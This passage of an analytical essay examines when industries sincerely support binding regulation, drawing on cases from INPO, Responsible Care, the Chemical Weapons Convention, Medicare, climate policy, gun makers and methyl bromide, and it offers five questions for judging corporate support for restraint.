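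Barnett and King measured the effect in chemicals by following the share prices of 735 firms through 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. They compared each firm's return over the five days after an accident with the return expected without one. Before the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, the average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. From then until the end of 1989, it cost them about 1.1 percent, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. The increase is less certain than it looks, because only about 4 percent of the observations come from before Bhopal, which implies a handful of accidents.

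Shared harm gives firms a reason to want a rule that binds all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has ten equal firms, and each careless firm's accidents have an expected cost of 2 to every firm, including itself. Preventing them costs a firm 5. No firm will pay 5 to save itself 2. But if a rule makes all ten pay, each spends 5 and saves 20.

With the same numbers, a firm gains more by only pretending to comply. If the other nine pay, it saves 18 and spends nothing, whereas it would gain 15 by complying. The firms may also find it cheaper to calm the public than to prevent accidents. If a joint publicity campaign costs each firm 1 and removes 90 percent of the harm to reputations, each gains 17 while the accidents continue.

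### Three Mile Island and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the shares of electric utilities fell as a group. That year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, gives the fullest account of INPO. Rees found that safety practices before the accident had been appalling and considers INPO's success surprising.

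INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who watch the crews at work and review how managers deal with problems. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but presents them to the utilities' chief executives when they meet, so an executive with a bad grade has to face the people whose companies would suffer from an accident at that plant. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

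The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can shut a plant down, which INPO can't. According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected for itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Rees called the agency the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Disapproval from peers was harder for utilities to ignore when those peers might call the NRC.

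It also helped that the industry had few companies and that most of them were local monopolies whose rates the states set, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. In terms of the invented example, customers covered part of the 5 that each firm paid for precautions.

INPO's share of the improvement is hard to isolate because the government also acted. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more regulation and stricter enforcement after the accident. INPO's role was to make operators run their reactors more carefully, and it set no limit on how many they could build. Barnett and King noted in 2008 that regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant since the accident, which they attributed to lasting public concern. That would be a severe restraint, but the industry hadn't asked for it. Utilities had also begun canceling reactors before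 1979 because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

### Bhopal and Responsible Care

On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Warren Anderson, the company's chairman, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Some insurers seemed to agree, since they became reluctant to cover any business that handled chemicals, however harmless. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In the industry's polls, people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies.

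In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose roughly 180 members produced most of the country's chemicals, adopted the Responsible Care program. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which contained more than a hundred management practices on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Nash, who compared such codes across industries for the National Academies, found that trade associations imposed them only in industries the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

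The codes told companies what to organize but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without saying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

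King and Lenox tested whether members nevertheless cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reported to the government from 1987 to 1996 by 3,606 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

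Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the other firms improved faster than before, while members continued at roughly their old pace.

The finding that members did worse is uncertain. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and others was no longer statistically significant. This test is weak because it can detect an effect only in the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. But no version of the analysis showed members improving faster than other firms, which was the program's aim.

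Responsible Care apparently helped the industry in another way. Barnett and King found that after 1989 an average accident had a negligible effect on other companies' shares. The change came from accidents at member companies, which now hurt other companies' shares less, whether or not those companies were members. They think the reason was information. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, briefed local officials and helped one another respond to accidents, and the association spent millions on advertising.

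Together, the two studies suggest that Responsible Care repaired the industry's reputation without making its members cut pollution faster. In this it resembles the publicity campaign in the invented example. The comparison isn't exact, because one study measured routine emissions and the other investors' reactions to accidents, and the program may have improved safety in ways neither study measured. But if it mainly improved the industry's reputation, it reduced the industry's need for a binding rule.

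Responsible Care may also have been meant to influence legislation. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that the association's representatives were drafting the program around the time Congress was debating changes to the Clean Air Act. The program had much in common with those changes, which required companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophe might happen and write a plan to prevent it.

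In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recounts that the industry initially showed some resistance to the findings but later strengthened the program by adding outside auditors and a procedure for disciplining members. He reports signs of improvement, including that members had become more likely to use management systems that reduce toxic waste. Greater use of those systems is not direct evidence of lower emissions, and King was partly judging the influence of his own research.

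### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical companies lobbied successfully against ratifying the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Seventy years later their trade association was lobbying for a much stronger treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, bans making and possessing the weapons as well as using them. It also requires companies to report what they make and to admit international inspectors, because many ordinary chemicals can be turned into weapons. One solvent used in ballpoint ink, for example, is a single step from mustard agent.

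Companies risked losing trade secrets, because inspectors might come from competing countries. The association's president said in 1997 that senators were always surprised to find "of all people, the chemical industry representative" supporting the treaty (Remillard 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*).

Karen Winzoski's article in the Nonproliferation Review (2011) attributes the change mainly to the industry's wish to repair its image after the scandal over Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and after later disasters. Companies also refused to produce a new generation of chemical weapons for the US government. This is better evidence of a changed attitude than a press release, because they were turning down business. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, gives three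 reasons why the association began supporting a ban in 1978: its members no longer made such weapons, they preferred helping to write the treaty to having one imposed on them, and opposing it would have looked terrible.

The competing explanation is trade. The treaty restricts sales of certain chemicals to and from countries that stay outside it. If the United States had not ratified, rules that American negotiators had wanted for rogue states would have applied to American companies. The association estimated that up to $600 million a year was at risk. Remillard reports this as lost exports, while *Industry, business support CWC*, from the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, describes $500–600 million of two-way trade.

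Even the higher figure is only about 1 percent of the industry's annual chemical exports of more than $60 billion. The timing also counts against trade as the original motive, because the association had supported a ban for nearly two decades before the Senate's decision. But the trade limits help explain why the association campaigned so hard in the spring of 1997, when the treaty was about to take effect with or without the United States.

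Opponents suspected other commercial motives. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the industry hoped to sell more chemicals to countries like Iran. Frederick Webber, the association's president, was "outraged" by this kind of charge at a hearing on April 15, 1997, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). The suspicion had some basis. The Office of Technology Assessment had expected the treaty to eventually loosen some American export controls, and thought this gave the industry a strong incentive to support it. But by 1997 the Commerce Department was promising to keep its controls on Iran and Libya.

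The details of the treaty make it unlikely that big companies supported it to keep smaller ones out of the market, though Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defense, had argued that big companies can cope with regulation that has this effect. About 2,000 plant sites would have to file reports, but more than 90 percent of them would only have to fill out a three-page form. Webber testified that only some 200 facilities faced both reporting and inspection, and that most of these belonged to the association's members. The companies asking for the treaty would therefore bear most of its burden.

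They may have cared more about competitors abroad. "The treaty simply forces other nations to do what we are already doing," Webber told the senators. In 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts had asked negotiators to extend inspections to many more kinds of plants. The original plan covered chemicals made mainly in Western countries, and the wider plan would spread the burden. DuPont had wanted a treaty on CFCs for a similar reason.

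Reputation explains better than trade why the industry started supporting the treaty and kept supporting it for so long. But the companies gave up little by doing so, because they had already stopped making the banned product and had helped write the inspection rules that protected their secrets. Winzoski's 2007 thesis, *The effects of American scientific communities and industry*, concludes that companies involved in defense can have motives beyond their own finances. That may be true, but a ban on something they still wanted to sell would be a stronger test. The Senate approved the treaty nine days after the hearing.

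### When a crisis leads to binding rules

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Teams from INPO and other utilities | Each company checks itself | International inspectors |
| Cost of failing | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, a possible NRC shutdown | Expulsion, which the association never used | Penalties under national law |
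| Limit on the industry's main products | None | None | None, apart from controls on chemicals that can become weapons |

All three followed a loss of trust, but the size of the scandal can't explain why only two had force, since Bhopal killed thousands of people and led to the weakest of them. King and Lenox propose that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders", people who can find out how each company behaves and can punish it. Nuclear operators already had a regulator with that power, and the weapons treaty created inspectors and relied on governments to act on their findings. The chemical companies' own program had no such outsiders until the companies added auditors.

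The bottom row matters more for restraint as defined here. Lost trust made these industries accept supervision of how they worked, but none of them asked for limits on the products they depended on for income. Philip Morris, which sought regulation partly to improve its image, likewise opposed the FDA's later proposals on menthol and nicotine.

A common objection to relying on crises is that public attention fades before anyone writes the rules. Responsible Care arrived almost five years after Bhopal. The Nation describes how a Republican Congress attacked the stricter nuclear regime in the 1990s, when memory of Three Mile Island had faded. Companies that expect public attention to fade can promise reforms and wait until it does.

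To check whether investors had forgotten Bhopal by the 1990s, Barnett and King added the time since the disaster to their analysis. It explained nothing significant beyond what the start of Responsible Care already explained. This is some evidence that reputations do not recover just because time passes, although the effects of time and of Responsible Care are hard to separate when both would work in the same direction.

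A crisis can speed up rules that officials are already preparing. The EPA was working toward a court-ordered decision on CFCs when scientists reported the ozone hole. Governments began negotiating over chemical weapons in the early 1970s. After Iraq used them against Iran and then threatened to use them in the 1991 Gulf War, the negotiators realized, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, that they had a "limited window of opportunity" before interest faded. They finished the treaty text in September 1992. After Bhopal, Congress took about two years to require companies to disclose their toxic emissions and six to require plans for preventing accidents, and neither law limited what the companies could make.

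## The argument that industries only changed tactics

Skeptics think most companies that stopped opposing restraint never came to want it and supported it only to avoid something worse. This argument comes mainly from political scientists who study how the United States got public pensions and health insurance. They still disagree about whether employers wanted either.

### Why support appears when business is weak

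Hacker and Pierson begin with the power that companies have even when they don't lobby. Before the 1930s the states made most American social policy, and each state feared that employers would leave if it burdened them. By 1929 only six states had old-age pension laws, which supported about 1,000 people nationwide. The Depression moved these decisions to Washington. Companies could leave a state far more easily than they could leave the country, so employers now had to rely on lobbying politicians who had become less friendly to them.

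Many employers then accepted federal pensions. Hacker and Pierson call this kind of preference "induced" because it reflects what a group thinks it can get rather than what it wants. They don't claim all business support is induced. Employers really wanted workers' compensation laws, for example, which replaced unpredictable lawsuits over injuries with automatic payments. When the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) surveyed 25,000 employers in 1910, 95 percent were in favor.

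Peter Swenson, a political scientist at Yale, attributes the Social Security Act of 1935 to employers' interests instead. As Broockman summarizes the theory, large firms that already paid for pensions were at a disadvantage against smaller competitors that didn't, and the Depression made this disadvantage harder to bear. A government program would remove it. The timing of the act can't settle the dispute, because the Depression changed both the economy and the balance of political power.

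Medicare, the health insurance program Congress created for older Americans in 1965, is a better test. The November 1964 election greatly improved its chances of passing but did not change what it would cost employers.

### The dispute over Medicare

In January 1964 Karl Schlotterbeck of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that "we do not need social security medicine". That September the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) told its field staff to get businesses to contact every member of the House and oppose Medicare. After the Democrats won a landslide, the NAM concluded that it could count on only two opponents of Medicare on the House committee in charge of the bill, and it urged its members to support an alternative by John Byrnes, the committee's senior Republican. By May 1965 Schlotterbeck was telling senators that some retired people did have trouble paying for hospital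 care, and that the government should increase their cash benefits.

Anyone who read only the statements from 1965 would think organized business had come to favor government help with medical bills. Broockman, following Hacker and Pierson, calls this the "problem of preferences". Companies may misstate what they want for several reasons. Some drug companies backed the Affordable Care Act of 2010 in return for concessions, although many of them seem to have preferred no law at all. Other companies may offer support to get into the negotiations.

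Private letters can mislead too. In February 1965 M. E. Feary, who supervised employee benefits at the NAM, wrote to Byrnes and listed five features of the Byrnes plan that industry could strongly support. Swenson cited this letter as a sign that employers' interests had shifted. Broockman points out that all five features made the plan better than the administration's, which does not show that employers preferred it to no plan.

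Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, replies that many large companies supported Medicare and that their support was "genuine, not strategic". Swenson describes the NAM as a small, very conservative group that spoke for few of them. The evidence cited includes a 1964 memo by the auto workers' union, titled "Potential Big 3 Savings with Medicare", and an interview in which Byrnes recalled that General Motors apparently thought it might benefit in the long run.

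*Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences* (Broockman 2019) replies that the words Byrnes attributed to the company were "maybe we might". General Motors could also have been playing down Medicare to get Byrnes to concentrate on fighting bills the company feared more. Swenson had noted that in 1965, 37 state manufacturers' associations signed a statement that raised no objection to Medicare's core. One of them, from Illinois, had called Medicare "socialistic legislation" the year before.

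The Byrnes plan itself is harder for the skeptics to explain. Swenson (2019) observes in *Health Care Business and Historiographical Exchange* that it covered drugs, outpatient care and nursing homes, while the administration's bill covered only hospital care. This makes it an odd choice for a group that wanted as little government insurance as possible. Broockman answers that the plan was voluntary and financed separately from Social Security, and that Byrnes privately expected it to fail.

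Chapin (2019), a historian of health insurance, sides with Swenson and agrees that trade associations often fought reform without strong support from their members. The two sides are partly talking about different organizations. Broockman's evidence that the NAM and the Chamber changed only their tactics is convincing, since both reversed themselves within months and the NAM cited the election as the reason in its own records. But this evidence doesn't show what General Motors wanted, and one politician's recollection is weak evidence either way.

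Swenson has better evidence from Europe. The Swedish Employers' Confederation opened its confidential minutes, its letters and a former chief executive's diaries, which indicated that employers had been content to let the Social Democrats build their system of social insurance. *Yes, and Comparative Analysis Too* (Swenson, 2004) gives the example of Henry Axel Bueck, who ran the main association of German industrialists. Bueck supported the social insurance laws of the 1880s when they passed and still praised them some twenty years later, although they had failed in the government's aim of drawing workers away from socialism. Companies often adapt to a law once it has passed, but that can't explain why Bueck supported these laws from the start.

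### The climate coalition of 2009

The US Climate Action Partnership, the lobby behind the 2009 climate bill, included companies with opposite interests. Under the bill's cap-and-trade system, the government would limit total emissions and require companies to have a permit for each ton they emitted. Companies could buy these permits from one another. A utility that burned coal would need many permits, while one that ran nuclear plants would need few and could sell its electricity at the higher price that coal plants would have to charge.

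The coalition began in talks between environmental groups and General Electric, the country's largest maker of wind turbines, and had 32 members by the end of 2008. *The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013), which draws on interviews with more than 75 people involved in the campaign for the bill, found that the companies joined because they thought a law was coming and wanted to shape it, and because they hoped to keep the EPA from regulating them directly. "You're either at the table or on the menu," said Michael Parr, a lobbyist for DuPont, one of the founding members. The head of ConocoPhillips, an oil company that also joined, did not want fifty states writing fifty programs.

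Figures collected by Vormedal and Meckling show how differently the cap would have affected five utilities:

| Utility | Power generation | Expected effect of the cap | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Electric Power | 84 percent coal | A cost, mostly recovered through free permits | Supported a cap with free permits |
| Duke Energy | Nearly 70 percent coal | A cost, mostly recovered through free permits | Supported a cap with free permits |
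| Exelon | Over 90 percent nuclear | A gain equal to 36 percent of operating income | Supported the cap and left the US Chamber of Commerce |
| Pacific Gas & Electric | No coal, much nuclear and hydropower | A gain of 8 percent | Supported the cap and left the Chamber |
| Southern Company | Highest compliance costs of any utility | A large cost | Opposed the cap and spent over $21 million on climate lobbying in 2007–08 |

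The fight over free permits was about who would pay. Barack Obama had promised during the campaign to auction every permit, and the coal utilities and oil companies in the coalition strongly opposed auctioning any. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility emits 10 million tons and permits sell for $15 a ton. If the government auctions every permit, the utility pays $150 million. If the government gives the utility 80 percent of the permits it needs, the utility pays $30 million for the rest. The national cap is the same in both cases, so a request for free permits doesn't show that a company opposes the cap.

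Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, concluded from a case study of the fight that industry had mobilized mainly to keep things as they were, while companies joined the coalition in case a law proved unavoidable. The oil companies' continued membership of the American Petroleum Institute, which worked to undermine the bill, supports that conclusion.

Duke's record is more mixed than this suggests. It quit a coal lobby over the group's stance on the bill, according to a headline in BusinessGreen's *US Cap* collection. Quitting meant losing an ally, and a company that only wanted a say in the bill could have stayed in both groups. Still, Duke had a practical reason to want the bill to succeed, because the EPA was ready to act if it failed.

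Exelon and Pacific Gas & Electric are good evidence for Swenson's side. But they stood to make money from the cap, so their support doesn't show whether a company will accept a limit that hurts it.

The House passed the bill in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. BP and ConocoPhillips left the coalition in early 2010, while senators were still drafting their version. A BP spokesperson quoted in Energy Risk's *Oil majors go solo with emissions campaign* linked the decision to the stage the legislation had reached, "as it becomes more focused on specific details".

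### ExxonMobil's carbon tax

ExxonMobil opposed the 2009 bill, but in 2017 it helped found the Climate Leadership Council, which campaigned for the carbon tax of $40 a ton. The skeptics' usual explanation, that companies support a rule to head off a harsher one, fits this badly because Donald Trump was president and was repealing federal climate rules. *Big Oil and Climate Regulation*, an analysis of eight oil companies, attributes the companies' support for the tax to their growing stake in natural gas, which the tax would have favored over coal.

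Their production figures support this only in part. Between 2007 and 2017 ExxonMobil's gas output rose by 9 percent while its oil output fell by 13 percent. But ConocoPhillips, whose gas output fell by 36 percent, gave $2 million to promote the tax, twice as much as ExxonMobil, Shell or BP. Gas still made up over 40 percent of its output, so it could have gained from the tax even while selling gas fields. The plan offered other benefits too. It would have replaced federal carbon rules for power plants and factories, and until 2019 it included protection from lawsuits over past emissions.

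In June 2021 Britain's Channel 4 News broadcast a video that undercover reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, had recorded. Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington, thought he was talking to a recruiter when he said that a carbon tax was not going to happen and that supporting one gave the company "a talking point". Darren Woods, the chief executive, apologized and said the comments "in no way represent the company's position", which was that carbon pricing was important. The company added that the people in the recordings had never helped develop its policies. The Climate Leadership Council suspended ExxonMobil that August.

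As a job candidate, McCoy may have exaggerated to seem shrewd, and he did not set the company's climate policy. But lobbyists know how their employer uses its policy positions in Washington, and his account makes commercial sense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tax would cost a company 20, and that endorsing it raises the chance of passage by one percentage point. The endorsement's expected cost is 0.2, so a gain in reputation worth 1 would outweigh it. If the endorsement raised the chance by ten points, its expected cost would be 2, and the company would do better to keep quiet.

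Duke backed a bill that it thought might pass so that it could influence the terms, while ExxonMobil, if McCoy was right, backed a tax because it would not pass. The recording doesn't rule out the natural gas explanation, since a company could expect to gain from a tax and also expect never to see one. But it does make four years of steady support under a friendly government weaker evidence of sincerity than it had seemed.

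### Questions to ask about a company's support

These cases suggest five questions to ask when a company, whether a utility or an AI developer, says that it supports restraint.

- Does the rule cost the company anything? If it costs nothing, the company's support may well last but says little about whether it would accept a real limit. If it costs a lot, there is probably a threat behind the support. European manufacturers received free carbon permits to protect them from foreign competitors that paid nothing for their emissions. In Carbon Market Watch's *Climate hypocrisy* (2025), the campaign group describes them lobbying to keep the permits even as the European Union introduces a charge on imports to replace that protection.
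- Does it take the same position in front of every audience? Broockman applied this test to Wilbur Mills, the congressman who put together the final Medicare bill. In November 1965 Mills toured chambers of commerce in Arkansas taking credit for the year's laws, but never for Medicare. For a company, the comparison might be between what it tells legislators and what it tells investors.
- What do its trade groups and political donations do? A company may stay in an association for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule, so leaving one is stronger evidence than staying. With money, the proportions matter. The four oil companies gave $5 million in total to promote the carbon tax. A 2019 report that *Big Oil and Climate Regulation* cites claimed that five large oil companies were spending $195 million a year to block, delay or control climate rules.
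- Does it support a specific text? BP favored a national carbon tax, but in 2018 it spent over $13 million to defeat one in Washington State, which it said treated its refineries unfairly. In 2021 the NAM called for a single federal climate policy. The World Resources Institute, a research group that had helped found the 2009 coalition, noted that the NAM's recommendations didn't mention a carbon price and included language about displacing state policies and climate lawsuits. Philip Morris supported giving the FDA power over cigarettes, and its parent company then opposed the agency's main proposals for using it.
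- Does the support survive when the threat lifts? General Motors' support for strict fuel economy rules did not, as it showed after several elections. The ExxonMobil case suggests a further check, because a friendly government also makes it safe to endorse a rule that has no chance. It is worth asking whether the company still supports the rule when it is about to pass.

No single answer is decisive. A company can fail the test on specific texts because a bill is badly written, and almost any company will ask for better terms. The last two questions are probably the most useful, because a company can prepare a consistent message in advance but has to choose a side when a real bill comes to a vote or a hostile government leaves office. They also take the longest to answer, so someone deciding in 2009 whether to trust BP's support would have had to rely on the first three.

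### When insincere support becomes law

Reformers can reply that a company's motives matter less than whether its support helps pass a law. Byrnes offered a health plan mainly to give Republicans an alternative to Medicare. The American Medical Association, which also opposed Medicare, had its own plan and spent more than $900,000 on advertisements about how little the administration's plan would cover. On March 2, 1965, Mills proposed combining the three plans. The administration's hospital insurance became Medicare Part A, the Byrnes plan for doctors' bills became Part B, and the association's plan for the poor became Medicaid. Byrnes, who according to one witness "just sat there with his mouth open", could not easily argue against a bill that contained his own plan.

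Policy feedback can then give companies reasons to keep the law, as it did for the refrigerant makers. Hacker and Pierson describe something similar after the Social Security Act, when employers who saw no hope of repeal redesigned their private benefits around the federal program. This helped to entrench the program, whether or not the employers had been sincere in 1935.

But Mills did not need Byrnes's votes. The 1964 election had already given Medicare a majority, so the opponents' insincere proposals only made the law bigger. In 2009 the environmental groups needed sixty votes in the Senate and were counting on their corporate partners to win over lawmakers from coal states. Companies that had joined to shape a law they thought was inevitable had little reason to use their influence to get it passed. When the Senate gave up on the bill in 2010, the coal utilities had no national cap to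 adapt to, so they had no new investments to protect.

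## Industries that held out and support that faded

Most of the industries described so far changed their position, and almost any explanation seems to work when researchers test it only on industries that changed. Gun makers and the producers of methyl bromide, a farm pesticide, faced much the same pressures as cigarette companies and CFC makers but held out. Some American electric utilities, by contrast, went to court to keep a limit on their own emissions after the government had stopped wanting it.

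### Gun makers and the 2005 immunity law

In October 1998, a month before the tobacco companies signed their settlement with the states, New Orleans sued Smith & Wesson, the country's largest gun maker. The city wanted repayment for the costs of gun violence, which it blamed partly on guns sold without locks or other safety devices. More than two dozen cities filed or threatened similar suits. The Columbine school shooting followed in April 1999. That December, Andrew Cuomo, who ran the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), said he might sue on behalf of the country's 3,191 public housing authorities.

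According to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a report by campaigners against the gun industry, Cuomo's staff called five manufacturers, and at first none responded. Then Ed Shultz, Smith & Wesson's chief executive, agreed to talk in secret. Glock joined the talks in February 2000 and left in early March.

In an agreement signed on March 17, Smith & Wesson promised to fit its handguns with locks and hidden serial numbers, to design no new gun that could take a large-capacity magazine, and to hold its dealers to a code of conduct. It would also spend 2 percent of its revenue on developing a "smart gun" that only an authorized user could fire. In return, the governments that signed would drop their suits and file no similar ones (HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*). Seventeen local governments had done so by June, when Philadelphia joined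 them (HUD's *Cuomo and Street Announce Philadelphia Joins Communities Dropping Lawsuits* (2000)).

The concessions may have been smaller than they sounded. The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) reported that the company itself described the deal as mostly codifying existing practice. The center favored gun control and thought the deal too weak. But the president of the gun industry's trade group, who thought the deal went too far, also said that other large makers were already doing some of what it required.

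Gun owners boycotted the company anyway. The National Rifle Association called the deal "a futile act of craven self-interest" (NRA, 2000). Smith & Wesson's sales fell by nearly 40 percent in a year, and Shultz lost his job. The British parent company, which had paid more than $100 million for Smith & Wesson in 1987, sold it for $15 million in 2001. The new Bush administration abandoned the agreement, and no other manufacturer signed one.

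Cuomo thought that any one of the lawsuits could bankrupt the gun industry, which is roughly what investors had feared for Reynolds. The important difference is that gun makers could hope for legal protection without giving anything up. While Smith & Wesson was negotiating, the industry and the NRA were lobbying state legislatures to forbid cities to sue, and by 2000 they had succeeded in thirteen states, including Texas, whose governor, George W. Bush, was running for president. Cuomo later summarized the other manufacturers' attitude as "We can wait this out." He had a motive to blame the election for the failure of his talks, but the thirteen state laws make his account believable.

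A rough calculation shows how good a bet waiting for immunity was. Suppose a gun maker is worth 100 with immunity, 60 under a settlement and 20 if the suits go on. It should wait if the chance of immunity is above 50 percent. A boycott that cuts the value of settling by 40 percent, to 36, lowers that threshold to 20 percent.

Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005. It bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes other people commit with their products. The exceptions include suits over defective products and suits against companies that knowingly break the laws on gun sales.

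Customers were the other large difference. Gun buyers had the NRA and could buy a competitor's gun, while smokers had no organization to fight the tobacco settlement and no leading brand that escaped the price rise. Smith & Wesson made its concessions alone, so it bore the whole punishment. Liggett also acted alone, but it gave the states documents to use against its competitors. None of the Smith & Wesson terms that Smoking Gun lists weakened the other gun makers' legal position.

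Gun makers could also argue that a criminal had caused the harm, whereas cigarette companies had no third party to blame. This may have weakened the cities' suits against them, though the tobacco companies had not lost a state case either when they offered to settle.

### Methyl bromide and the growers who needed it

Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting, destroys ozone. By one estimate, cutting its emissions by 10 percent could help the ozone layer as much as bringing the CFC phase-out forward by three years. In 1992 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to freeze its production, and in 1997 they set 2005 as the deadline for industrialized countries to stop using it. The same treaty had dealt with CFCs, so comparing the two cases is about as close to a controlled experiment as this subject allows.

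In 1998 the treaty's technical committee reported alternatives for 95 percent of methyl bromide's uses and found no crop that needed the chemical. But the producers, among them Great Lakes Chemical in the United States and Dead Sea Bromine in Israel, didn't make any of these alternatives and so had "no business interest" in them, as the committee's co-chair Jonathan Banks put it. CFC makers had helped the treaty's experts solve problems with replacements, whereas the makers of methyl bromide sat on the committee and disputed that replacements would work.

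The users were even more determined. In 1991 about half of the methyl bromide used in the United States went to two crops, Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. Refrigerator makers could absorb a much higher price for coolant, and their foreign competitors were bound by the same treaty. But strawberry growers sold a perishable crop in competition with other regions, and developing countries had until 2015 to stop using methyl bromide. By 2003 China had overtaken the United States as a supplier of frozen strawberries to Japan.

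Economists disagreed about how much the growers stood to lose. A study with funding from the California Strawberry Commission predicted that they would lose sales to competing regions. Another put their final costs at a fraction of the figure in the American government's request for an exemption. But even a modest loss can be worth fighting when it falls on a few growers and everyone shares the benefit of protecting the ozone layer.

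The growers' main success was the wording of the exemptions. A country could keep using CFCs after the deadline only where the use was "critical for health, safety or the functioning of society". For methyl bromide, the requesting government had only to find that going without it would cause a "significant market disruption". When other members resisted the American request in 2003, the US delegation warned that refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition" at home that supported the treaty. The members gave way and allowed American strawberry and tomato growers nearly 10,000 metric tons for 2005, the year the ban was supposed to begin. In 2007 the American exemptions still exceeded 5,000 tons, compared with about 700 for the European Union. They kept shrinking, and the last one for strawberry fields covered 2016, so governments got their phase-out without the industry's consent, but about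 a decade late.

The methyl bromide case supports the idea that producers need a substitute of their own, but halons, a group of chemicals used to put out fires, complicate it. Industrialized countries stopped making halons by the end of 1993, before they stopped making CFCs, although chemical replacements were not yet fully on the market. Most halon was never used on a fire, and users had large stocks, so they could manage for years by wasting less. Apparently, an industry can manage without a substitute if its customers don't need new supplies.

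### Utilities and the Clean Power Plan

After the 2009 climate bill failed, the Obama administration tried to limit power plants' carbon emissions through the EPA. The Clean Power Plan, published in October 2015, aimed to cut those emissions to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. Utilities could comply by burning gas instead of coal, closing coal plants, or building wind and solar farms. Opponents sued at once, and the Supreme Court put the plan on hold in 2016. The Trump administration later replaced it with a rule with no emissions target.

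A group of utilities led by Calpine, which relies on gas, had defended the plan in court, telling the judges they were "well positioned to comply with and benefit from" it. When the Trump administration replaced the plan, nine utilities went to court again to challenge the weaker rule. A company that only wanted to avoid something worse would have had no reason to challenge it.

Vormedal and Meckling explain the utilities' position by the power plants they owned. Between 2006 and 2017 Dominion, a large utility in the group, reduced coal from 47.5 to 15 percent of its generation and raised gas from 20 to 37 percent. NextEra increased wind and solar from 14 to 24 percent between 2011 and 2017. American Electric Power, which still got 70 percent of its power from coal, called the plan "too much too soon".

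Coal plants were losing their value, unlike the carmakers' gasoline models. By 2018, building a new wind or solar farm cost less than running an existing coal plant. Fracking had also made gas cheap. A utility that had closed its coal plants had little to gain from a rule that would let it burn coal.

*The home state effect* offers another explanation for the same events, which is that the utilities had already paid for compliance. Meckling and Trachtman (2023), in *The home state effect*, looked at 159 large utilities, which together owned 97 percent of the country's generating capacity. In the litigation over the plan, 26 opposed it, 13 supported it and 120 took no part. They scored each utility's home states on the strictness of their clean energy policies:

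| State policy score | Opposed the plan in court | Supported it in court |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 27 percent | 4 percent |
| Above the median | 5 percent | 13 percent |

The association between state policies and the side a utility took in the lawsuits remained when Meckling and Trachtman controlled for how much coal and carbon-free generation each utility owned. It became statistically weaker when they added the states' wealth, electricity prices and other characteristics. They think state rules had already forced some utilities to spend money that the federal plan would otherwise have required, so the plan added little to their costs. Utilities also like to stay on good terms with the state officials who regulate them. When Meckling and Trachtman looked at membership of climate lobbying coalitions instead of lawsuits, the Democratic share of a state's voters predicted a utility's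 side better than the state's policies did. Twenty-three of the utilities belonged to coalitions on both sides.

This makes the support look a little less independent of politics. The federal threat was gone by 2019, but utilities in New York and California still answered to state governments that wanted the limits.

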